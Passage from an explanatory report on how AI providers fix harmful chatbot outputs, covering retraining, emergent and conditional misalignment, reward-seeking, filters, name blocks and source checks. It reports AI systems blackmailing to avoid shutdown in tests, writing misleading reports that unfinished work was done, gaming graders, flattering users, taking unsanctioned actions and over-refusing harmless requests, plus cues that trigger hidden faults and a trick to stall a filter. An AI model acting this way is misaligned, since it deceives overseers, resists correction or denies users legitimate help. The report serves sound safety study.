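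Dangerous technical instructions also depend on specific knowledge, but if that knowledge is removed, a capable model may be able to rebuild part of it from harmless knowledge. Prejudice is more diffuse, but the sexism experiment suggests that engineers can weaken it without finding every sentence that taught it, though not reliably enough to promise that it is gone. Encouragement that endangers a person in crisis contains no forbidden fact. The same sentence may be good advice for someone else, so removing the ability to write it would make the chatbot worse for most users.

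An invented accusation is the hardest fault to cut out. In the earlier example, the chatbot invented Orrowby's conviction by combining accurate reports about Adam Orrowby and about other dentists. Engineers could switch off the parts of the model that produce "convicted" after the surname, but it might then write "found guilty" or "struck off", just as "Qwen" became "Alibaba". If they removed every such phrase, the model might no longer be able to report Adam's real conviction.

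The provider could instead edit the model to state that Ada Orrowby has no criminal record. This might work for her, at least in English. It would not help the next person with a half-familiar name, whose false conviction does not exist anywhere until the model generates it. To prevent such cases by editing, the provider would need to add correct information about everyone a user might ask about, including people who have never appeared in the model's training data.

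## Why does retraining fix one case and miss the next?

Unlike editing, retraining targets the tendency behind the mistakes. If the provider can train the model to answer "I don't know" when it has too little information about a person, that should protect Ada Orrowby as well as people the engineers have never heard of. This works only if the behavior extends to prompts that were not in the training.

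### From good examples to a score

Providers usually combine three methods. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) traces this standard recipe to InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in March 2022. The first method is fine-tuning on good answers written by people. For Orrowby, such an answer might be "I have no reliable information about this person."

Next, people read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices. In the usual formula, a one-point lead means that people would choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a two-point lead means 88%.

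Reinforcement learning then uses these scores to adjust the weights, often over thousands or millions of batches, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning*. For some tasks, an automatic check, such as a test of whether a program runs correctly, replaces the reward model. Lambert reports that large runs now use more than 10,000 chips for weeks, and that reinforcement learning on balance takes more computing power than pretraining.

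The usual objective has two parts:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

1. r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x. E means the average over the training prompts and the answers the model gives to them.
2. π is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage. KL measures how far the probabilities in π have moved from those in π_ref, and it is zero when they are identical.
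3. β sets the price of moving. A high β keeps the model close to its old behavior, and a low β lets it go further for a better score.

The penalty stops the model from losing ordinary language or useful skills for the sake of a slightly higher score, but it also limits how much the model can improve. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) studies the seemingly nonsensical wording that develops in models' written reasoning during reinforcement learning, and proves that developers cannot limit this drift without also limiting the expected reward.

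For a single prompt, the best balance gives each answer a new probability proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(score/β). The table applies this to three invented answers about Orrowby, with β set to 0.5. One scorer gives higher scores to detailed answers and cannot check facts, while the other checks them.

| Answer | Before training | Score for detail | Result | Score for accuracy | Result |
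|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I have no reliable information" | 5% | 0 | 0.6% | 1 | 5.5% |
| "She is a dentist" | 85% | 1 | 75.3% | 1 | 94.3% |
| "She is a dentist who was convicted of fraud" | 10% | 1.5 | 24.1% | −1 | 0.2% |

With the accurate scorer, the training nearly eliminates the accusation, though the probability never reaches zero. If β were 2, the accusation would still appear in 3.9% of answers. With the scorer that rewards detail, the same procedure makes the accusation more than twice as common.

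### What the score leaves out

The provider wants true and harmless answers, but training only teaches the model to give answers that score higher. Researchers use the term "reward misspecification" for a mismatch between the score and what the provider wants. For example, OpenAI used a thumbs-up signal in training that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

Better graders reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems whose write-ups convinced reviewers that unfinished work was done. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer had been told to look specifically for that kind of cheating. If a grader's approval sets the reward, training will strengthen whatever behavior won that approval, including writing persuasive false reports.

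Even a perfect score on the objective would not show how the model responds to prompts outside the training set, because both parts of the objective are averages over the training prompts. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change to them that improves one answer can alter thousands of others. It can also leave a closely related answer unchanged.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

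Emergent misalignment is the best-known example of training that changes behavior beyond the intended task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as praising Nazi ideology or claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%.

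In control experiments, models trained on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent the examples imply matters more than the code itself.

Other researchers have proposed different explanations. *Follow the Gradient* summarizes the view that a general shift toward bad behavior is more stable and fits the training examples better than a shift confined to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that the fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. But Betley and colleagues found the same effect in a base model, which had no safety training to erode, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

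Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the popular idea that the model takes on an evil persona. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how close the activations for 822 ordinary prompts were to those for the harmful training examples. The closer a prompt was, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the answers over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the pattern may be weaker for a single prompt. When they changed only the format, rewriting advice as code or code as advice, the rate of bad answers to general questions fell by 52.5% on average.

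A provider could use this by measuring the distances in advance and focusing its tests on the prompts most at risk. But the explanations are still contested. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that each is based on a different mix of models, data and training methods. They ran 13 harmful datasets on eight open models under a single procedure and scored eight kinds of bad behavior separately. Models with almost the same overall rate of bad behavior often misbehaved in different ways, so a provider that tracks only the overall rate may miss a new fault that replaces an old one.

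Providers don't deliberately train on insecure code. When Domingues and colleagues trained models on good answers to the same prompts, almost no emergent misalignment appeared. The more realistic danger is a bad batch among millions of good examples.

### When the lesson stays where it was taught

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that bad behavior can survive when developers mix good examples with the bad ones or add good ones afterward. Both methods appear to solve the problem, but the behavior can reappear when a prompt resembles the harmful training data. In one experiment, 20% of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest of safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful.

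| Training | Harmful answers to ordinary questions | Harmful answers with a cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | A request to format the answer as code |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | Near zero | 0.41% | The same request |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code that users had asked for | Near zero | 7.1% | A statement that the answer is for a class |

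The third row qualifies Betley and colleagues' control experiment, which had found no broad misbehavior in models trained this way. The second row is more encouraging, because later training on good answers removed most of the fault. But a rate of 0.41% would still mean about 4,100 harmful answers per million replies to prompts with the cue, and a provider that tested only ordinary questions would miss them.

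The cue can be an instruction that looks harmless. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a system prompt that described it as a malicious assistant. This technique, called inoculation, is meant to tie the bad behavior to the prompt, so that the model is less likely to behave badly without it. The resulting model behaved well on standard tests but badly under some harmless system prompts. One of the worst described the model as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and instructed it to reflect the tone of the post, which closely matches the old instructions xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. The same prompt had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1. An instruction can therefore be safe for one model and bring out a hidden fault in another, though the experiment doesn't establish what happened inside Grok.

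Retraining can also fail to carry over to other languages or to long conversations. If the training consists of short English chats, the fix will apply to a question in Hindi, or to the fiftieth message in a conversation, only to the extent that the network processes them similarly, which the training objective does not measure.

### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic ran into this problem when its models began to use software tools. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. That had been enough when people used the models mainly for chatting.

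The obvious fix was to train the model on scenarios like the test. The researchers generated about 10,000 scenarios in which the model could have reached its goal unethically but did not. They then measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Average rate of misconduct |
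|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, with good behavior | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies, with good behavior and good reasons for it | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the first set of near-copies helped surprisingly little, although every example showed the model resisting a similar temptation. The researchers then gave Claude extra instructions about ethics and openness while it wrote new answers, and removed those instructions before training. The new answers explained why the unethical option was wrong, and training on them worked far better.

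In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so they look much less like the test. Training on them still worked as well as training on near-copies, with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and led to better results in a separate, automated audit of the model's behavior. Training on near-copies did not reduce misconduct in such audits. It may even do harm, because it reduces misconduct on the test that would have revealed the wider problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

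The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. As the last step in preparing the advice examples, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely lower than with no additional training.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well. This cut one model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and in a separate experiment the benefits of such documents survived later reinforcement learning. By contrast, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same in realistic chat and agent tests as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. The companies used different documents, models and tests, and it is unclear which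 of these differences explains the conflicting results. Anthropic's own interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

For Orrowby, the lesson might be to train the model on why nobody should attribute a crime to a private person without a source. None of these experiments tested that. Such training may also work less well than it did for blackmail, because a model in the blackmail test has all the relevant facts in front of it. A model that accuses Orrowby would first have to recognize that it doesn't know whether the accusation is true.

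### Learning what the grader wants

Good behavior in training may also depend on what the model expects the grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

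The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the model believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents in which these preferences were swapped. They then had both copies promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and gave them a task that required it.

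| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version looks more honest than the early one when honesty appears to earn the reward, and much less honest otherwise. Testing only the first situation would have suggested that training had improved the model. In another example, a late version disregarded a user's request for an odd number when a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones.

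Reward-seeking is difficult to train away. If the provider penalizes false accusations, a reward-seeking model can avoid the penalty by being careful whenever it expects someone to check the facts. It will then score as well as a model that is always careful, so the training won't correct the difference between them.

These versions of o3 were not the one OpenAI released, and other models may differ. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect.

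How to prevent reward-seeking is also uncertain. Kutasov and colleagues found that more varied safety training carried over better to new situations. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning favors reward-seeking, because pleasing the grader works in every task. Both could be true, since varied training reinforces any habit that works across many tasks, whether or not the provider wants it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make such traits more common, so that developers can test arguments like these.

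### The cost of overcorrection

To be safe, a provider can reward the model more for declining to answer. In the invented example with the accurate scorer, "I have no reliable information" and "She is a dentist" each earned one point. Suppose the provider raises the score for declining to two.

| Answer | Declining earns 1 point | Declining earns 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| "I have no reliable information" | 5.5% | 30.3% |
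| "She is a dentist" | 94.3% | 69.6% |
| "She is a dentist who was convicted of fraud" | 0.20% | 0.15% |

The accusation was already rare, so the change prevents only one defamatory answer about Orrowby in every 2,000. But about 500 of every 2,000 users who ask about her no longer learn that she is a dentist. The model could also start refusing questions about Adam Orrowby, whose conviction is real, or a patient's question about the side effects of a drug. Researchers call refusals of harmless requests over-refusal.

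Safety tests can fail to show that retraining has made a model refuse too often. Domingues and colleagues count a refusal as good behavior for four of the eight behaviors they measure, including dangerous content and abuse, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on those four. They therefore report refusals and general ability separately. A provider needs to do the same, using a large set of harmless requests, to know whether a repair was worthwhile.

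### Why faults return in new versions

A new model trained from scratch starts with random weights, so earlier corrections don't carry over unless the provider repeats the training that produced them. Even then, the new model may respond to that training differently. A fault can also recur if the provider finds its cause too late. GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins because OpenAI began training it before finding the cause.

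New abilities can expose gaps in earlier training that did not matter before, as happened with Claude's safety training once the models could use tools. Later training for other purposes can also weaken a repair. Domingues and colleagues cite research in which even harmless fine-tuning made models less likely to refuse dangerous requests. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that repeatedly went through misbehavior and repair as the fine-tuning data changed. At first a few good examples seemed to fix the models almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models became susceptible to misbehavior again.

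Old models can also pass on their faults, because developers often train new models on text that earlier ones wrote. Lambert reports that several developers now train a separate specialist model for each field and then combine their abilities in a single final model. Checking the text for harmful content may not keep those faults out. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers used insecure code to make GPT-4.1 misbehave, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned, although its training data contained nothing that a reviewer would have recognized as harmful.

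## How much can instructions, filters and source checks stop?

Editing and retraining take time, and Ada Orrowby wants the accusation gone now. The provider's fastest options don't change the model's weights. It can add a line to the system prompt, put a filter between the model and the user, block her name, or check each answer against sources before anyone reads it. None of these requires the engineers to know why the model calls her a fraudster. But the model itself still has a 10% chance of writing "convicted", so she is protected only where the safeguard is running and works.

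### Adding an instruction

A system prompt is ordinary text, so a company can change it without any training. Fortune (2025) cites Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, as saying that new instructions can change a chatbot's behavior quickly without a full update. OpenAI's first fix for GPT-4o's flattery was a change to the system prompt. An instruction also takes little compute, since it adds only a few dozen tokens to each request.

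Companies often use instructions as a stopgap. In July 2025, critics noticed that Grok 4 was consulting Elon Musk's opinions on contested subjects. xAI added a line to the system prompt telling the model not to base its preferences on its developers' public statements. According to The Decoder (2025), the prompt also included a note that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

An instruction makes a model more likely to comply but doesn't guarantee it, and the size of the effect depends on the model. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 194 Italian cards from Taboo, a party game in which players describe a word without using certain related words. When the prompt did not mention the forbidden words, 25% to 34% of the models' descriptions happened to follow the rules. When the prompt listed them, Google's small Gemma 3 model followed the rules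 91% of the time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b followed them 72% of the time when it answered directly and 97% when it reasoned in writing first.

Software can also enforce such a ban by setting the probability of the forbidden tokens to zero. This raised Gemma's score to 98.5%, and nearly all the remaining failures were descriptions that gave away the answer itself. But a description can still convey the idea without the banned words, as the game requires. When Gemma read its own descriptions, the answer was among its ten most likely guesses for 11.3% of those written under the instruction and 17.0% of those written under one form of the enforced ban. Similarly, a ban on "convicted" after Orrowby's name would still let a model suggest a conviction in other words.

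A provider that adds an instruction for every complaint will soon have a long list. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 simple rules at once, such as word limits and required phrases. With 80 rules, no answer from any model followed all of them. Even a model that followed each rule 99% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all 80 in only 45% of its answers. A model given a long list might still follow the rule about Orrowby, but the provider couldn't count on it.

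Instructions are also less reliable in some conversations than in others. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a research review, cites studies in which models followed their instructions less closely as conversations went on, or followed a low-priority instruction more reliably than a conflicting high-priority one.

Naming the forbidden statement in an instruction carries a risk. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) argues that an instruction not to use a word does suppress it, but competes with a prompt that already makes that word likely. The Taboo results suggest that such instructions usually help. Even so, "Never say that Ada Orrowby was convicted of fraud" would put her name next to the crime in every user's conversation. If the company publishes its system prompt, as xAI does, it would also publish the accusation.

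### The arithmetic of rare harm

A filter can block a harmful answer even when the model doesn't follow its instructions. It scores how likely the user's message or the model's answer is to be harmful, and the software blocks the answer if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones.

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose a chatbot handles one billion messages, and 10,000 of them (one in 100,000) lead to a harmful output. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless messages would stop 9,500 harmful outputs and miss 500. It would also block about a million harmless messages, or roughly 105 for each harmful output it stops.

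The table shows how this changes with the false alarm rate and the amount of harm. The filter catches 95% of harmful outputs in every row.

| Harmful outputs per billion messages | Harmless messages wrongly flagged | Harmful outputs missed | Harmless messages blocked | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 500 | 1 million | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 500 | 500,000 | 1.9% |
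| 10,000 | 0.001% | 500 | 10,000 | 49% |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 500,000 | 990,000 | 91% |

The filter in the top row is still useful because it cuts harmful outputs by a factor of 20. That reduction probably justifies a million refusals if the harmful outputs are instructions that could help someone build a weapon, but probably not if they are tasteless jokes. Human reviewers could approve some of the harmless messages the filter blocked, but at one minute per alarm they would need about 16,800 hours, and users expect an answer in seconds.

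### What production filters achieve

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its constitutional classifiers, filters that mainly guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain language, which might allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making a banned chemical. A model uses these rules to generate examples for training the filters.

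Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the first version with the design that the company published in January 2026.

| | First version | 2026 design |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tests | Success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% | One serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

Most of the savings in compute come from checking messages in two stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate version in which a small filter read everything and passed about 10% of the traffic to a second filter that used roughly three times as much compute. If the small filter uses one unit per message and the second uses three, the average is 1.3 units per message, compared with 3 if the second filter read everything. The small filter can raise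 many false alarms because it only refers messages for a closer look.

The 2026 design replaces the small filter with a linear probe, which adds almost no computation because it reuses activations the model has already produced. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier that reads the answer together with the question, since an answer can look harmless on its own. The system uses one-fortieth of the computation needed to run the question-and-answer classifier on everything.

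The 0.05% figure comes from a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the attack results come from testers who were trying to break the system. Those results do not show what share of harmful answers gets through in ordinary use. To measure that, Anthropic would have to find the harmful answers its filter missed.

Google uses a similar arrangement against requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that monitoring every request with a second, equally capable model could double the cost. They let a probe decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, less than 10% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination cost about one-fiftieth as much as Flash alone and made slightly fewer errors, though the margin was uncertain.

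Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging dilutes the evidence. Suppose ten neighboring tokens each get a danger score of 5 and all the others get 0. The average is 0.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens but 0.005 in one of 10,000, which looks safe. One of Google's new probes instead uses the highest weighted average across any ten neighboring tokens, which is 5 in both prompts. This helped with long prompts but did little against attackers who adapt to the filter.

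Average error rates can hide which users are most affected. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version of Anthropic's filter wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions in a general chemistry test but 26% of those in a graduate-level one. Larger filters made fewer such mistakes, so the errors came partly from the first filter's limited ability to interpret advanced chemistry.

Companies also partly choose how often their filters raise false alarms. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, along with many requests about computer security that were probably harmless. The software sent blocked requests to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered the switch. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'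 Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes the company as saying that the filters triggered in "less than five percent of sessions". That figure is not directly comparable with 0.05%, because a session can contain many messages and these filters covered more subjects. The filters also distorted independent tests. Fable 5's score on one set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

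Fixing a filter is usually faster than fixing a model, but it can still take weeks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of rewriting the rules with experts, generating new training data and retraining the filter. This cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. When researchers at Amazon found a way around the security filter, Anthropic trained a new one in less than three weeks. The new filter blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but it flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

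Other filters make a very different mix of errors. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 of them and found that some, including Google's ShieldGemma models, wrongly blocked safe content far more often than they let unsafe content through. Advertised accuracy can also be misleading. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that an open filter was right on 91% of published test prompts but only 34% of newly written ones.

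### What a filter cannot see

Anthropic and Google can build these filters because text about weapons or cyberattacks can be recognized by its topic. A false accusation can have the same wording as a true one. "Orrowby was convicted of insurance fraud" is true of Adam, the accountant in the earlier example, and false of Ada. A filter that processes only the sentence cannot distinguish the two cases, however well its makers train it.

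Consent and age raise the same difficulty. An intimate picture can look the same whether or not the person in it agreed to its creation. Some adults and teenagers are hard to tell apart by appearance. A request may not reveal the user's age, even though an answer suitable for an adult can be dangerous for a child. Filters can guess from appearance or style, but improving them can't recover facts that the text or image doesn't contain.

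Anthropic had a similar problem in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A provider that lacks the fact it needs to make a decision can block everyone, let everyone through or get the fact from another source, such as an identity check or a signed consent form.

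Blocking a whole category of output is reasonable when its lawful uses matter little. For example, a general-purpose chatbot can refuse to make sexual images of any real person, even with that person's consent, and remain almost as useful. But if it refused to mention anyone's crimes, it could not answer many ordinary questions about history, the news or court cases.

### Blocking a name

OpenAI has used a narrower version of this remedy, blocking everything about one person. In late 2024, users discovered that certain names made ChatGPT reply "I'm unable to produce a response" or report an error, then end the chat. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. According to 404 Media, a name anywhere in the prompt was enough to trigger the block, even in the middle of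 a conversation.

Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue because ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery. He was the whistleblower who had exposed the misconduct. The dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, a law professor, and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Turley told 404 Media that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him.

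Ars Technica infers that OpenAI blocked the other names after similar complaints. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* calls this speculation. OpenAI did not answer Ars Technica's questions about the list. The pattern is also inconsistent, since ChatGPT would still discuss Mark Walters even though he had filed a defamation suit.

A name block is quick to write, cheap to run and very effective at its one task, but it's indiscriminate. The block on Hood's name stopped ChatGPT from calling him a criminal, but also from reporting that he had exposed the wrongdoing. For a while, OpenAI also blocked "David Mayer", a name that hundreds or thousands of people may share. A teacher with a David Mayer in class could not have used ChatGPT to sort the class list. According to the AI Incident Database, OpenAI first suggested that such gaps might protect people's privacy, then said one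 of its tools had flagged this name by mistake.

People can also use blocked names to stop ChatGPT deliberately. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in faint lettering on a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. Ars Technica points out that a website owner could add a blocked name to a page to keep ChatGPT from reading it.

The block covered only ChatGPT. Developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface could still get answers about the same people, so another company's chatbot could have repeated the false claims. OpenAI told one complainant that it could block personal details but not correct them.

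For Orrowby, a block would stop ChatGPT from calling her a fraudster by name, but also from telling patients where her practice is. It might still miss "Dr. A. Orrowby" or "the dentist on Mill Lane".

### Checking an answer against its sources

A source check is meant to supply the evidence that a filter lacks. The software splits an answer into separate claims, and a checking model assesses whether the pages cited in the answer support each one. The provider can then delete unsupported claims, withhold the answer or have the model rewrite it.

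A study of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, shows how much such a check would find. At the request of The New York Times, the AI startup Oumi ran 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions compiled by OpenAI. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article, reports that 85% of the answers were correct in October 2025. In February 2026, after Google had switched from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, 91% were correct. But the linked pages did not fully support 56% of the correct answers.

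*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) gives counts for the 1,609 Gemini 3 answers whose cited passages Oumi could retrieve.

| Answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the sources support every claim | 630 | 39% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 842 | 52% |
| Incorrect | 137 | 9% |

By these counts, 57% of the correct answers contained an unsupported claim, close to the newspaper's figure of 56%. The newspaper also reported a rise from 37% under Gemini 2, but that comparison is weaker because, in Webb's account, the 37% and 56% come from only 158 questions and are shares of all answers, not just the correct ones.

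Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. The results also depend on Oumi's checking model. Staff verified a small sample by hand, including 25 accurate answers, and found few mistakes. Webb concedes that nobody outside Google knows exactly what text Gemini received, so uncited passages may have supported some claims.

A strict source check can discard many correct answers, because an unsupported claim may well be true. If Google had withheld every answer with an unsupported claim, it would have lost 842 of the 1,472 correct ones. Deleting only the unsupported claims would have kept more of the answers, but would still have removed about a third of their claims.

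The newspaper's examples include errors that such a check could catch. When asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google answered that there was no record of his induction, but it linked to the organization's website, which listed him. A checking model that read the page should have detected the contradiction. It should also have flagged the claims about the two Munich publishers, which appeared in none of the linked pages. The court held that Google could at least have compared those claims with the pages.

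A source check can't catch an error that is in the source. Google said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the right year was 1986. One of its sources, a Wikipedia page, gave both years, so a checking model could have found support for the wrong one. Thomas Germain, a technology journalist, published a made-up ranking of the best hot-dog eaters in his profession, with himself first. A day later, Google repeated it and cited his post. A source check would have approved that answer because the post contained the claim. In Oumi's data, the cited sources supported roughly half of the claims in the incorrect answers, though many of the supported claims were probably true details alongside the mistake.

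When a chatbot answers from its weights alone, it cites no pages to check the answer against. The provider would first have to run a search, which adds time and cost. It could limit searches to risky statements by using a filter to select them. A filter can detect that a sentence accuses a named person of a crime, but not whether the accusation is true. The software could then search for evidence and delete the sentence if it finds none. If one answer in 1,000 contained such an accusation, a billion answers would require a million checks.

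This would probably stop the accusation against Ada Orrowby, since no page supports the claim that she committed fraud, and nobody would have to prove her innocence. But a weak checking model could still accept the article about Adam as support, because it contains the surname and the conviction. That would repeat the chatbot's confusion of the two people. To reject the article, the checking model has to detect that the convicted man is an accountant with a different first name. If the article gives only "A. Orrowby" and no profession, even a good checking model may be unable to tell the two apart.

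## How could a company show that the output will not come back?

Whichever repair the provider chooses, Ada Orrowby will want proof that the chatbot won't call her a fraudster again. A few clean answers to the question that produced the accusation would prove little, because only one run in ten went wrong before the repair. Results also vary between runs of longer tasks. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, a team that stopped after ten runs would have had about a 10% chance of seeing none.

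### What a clean test proves

If n independent tests produce no failures, the provider can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If each output fails with probability p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, and any higher failure rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

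| Clean tests | The failure rate could still be as high as | Failures per day at that rate, with one billion outputs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 million | One in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | One in a billion | 1 |

Even after three million clean tests, a model that produces a billion outputs a day could still produce up to a thousand harmful ones daily, though "under one in a million" would sound reassuring in court. The true number might be zero, but the tests can't show that. A single failure among the three million would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests.

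The rule also assumes that someone detects every failure. If the software that checks the answers misses half of the false accusations, the limit doubles to 6/n. A search can also miss whole batches of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first scan missed transcripts, which it found only while assembling material to share with the evaluation group METR.

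Independent tests are hard to produce. Suppose the engineers write 30 versions of the question about Orrowby and run each one 100,000 times, for a total of three million tests. If the accusation depends mainly on the wording, the rule of three applies to the 30 wordings rather than the three million tests, and up to about 10% of all the ways to ask about her could still trigger it.

Finally, the result holds only for the system the engineers tested. A new model version, an extra line in the system prompt or a new page in the search results can change the probabilities, and the engineers then have to start the count again. In the Munich case, Google's false claims came back in different wording.

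### Estimating failures too rare to see

A prompt that produces a harmless answer in one test could still produce a harmful one later, so engineers can learn more from each test if they measure how likely a harmful answer was. For one exact sentence, they can calculate this by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without waiting for the model to produce it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such probabilities to predict failures in sets of prompts much larger than the ones they had tested. They looked at the worst prompts in a test set, because these account for much of the risk, and at how the worst probability grows as the set gets larger. If Q(n) is the probability for the worst prompt one would expect among n, they found that it roughly follows:

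−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

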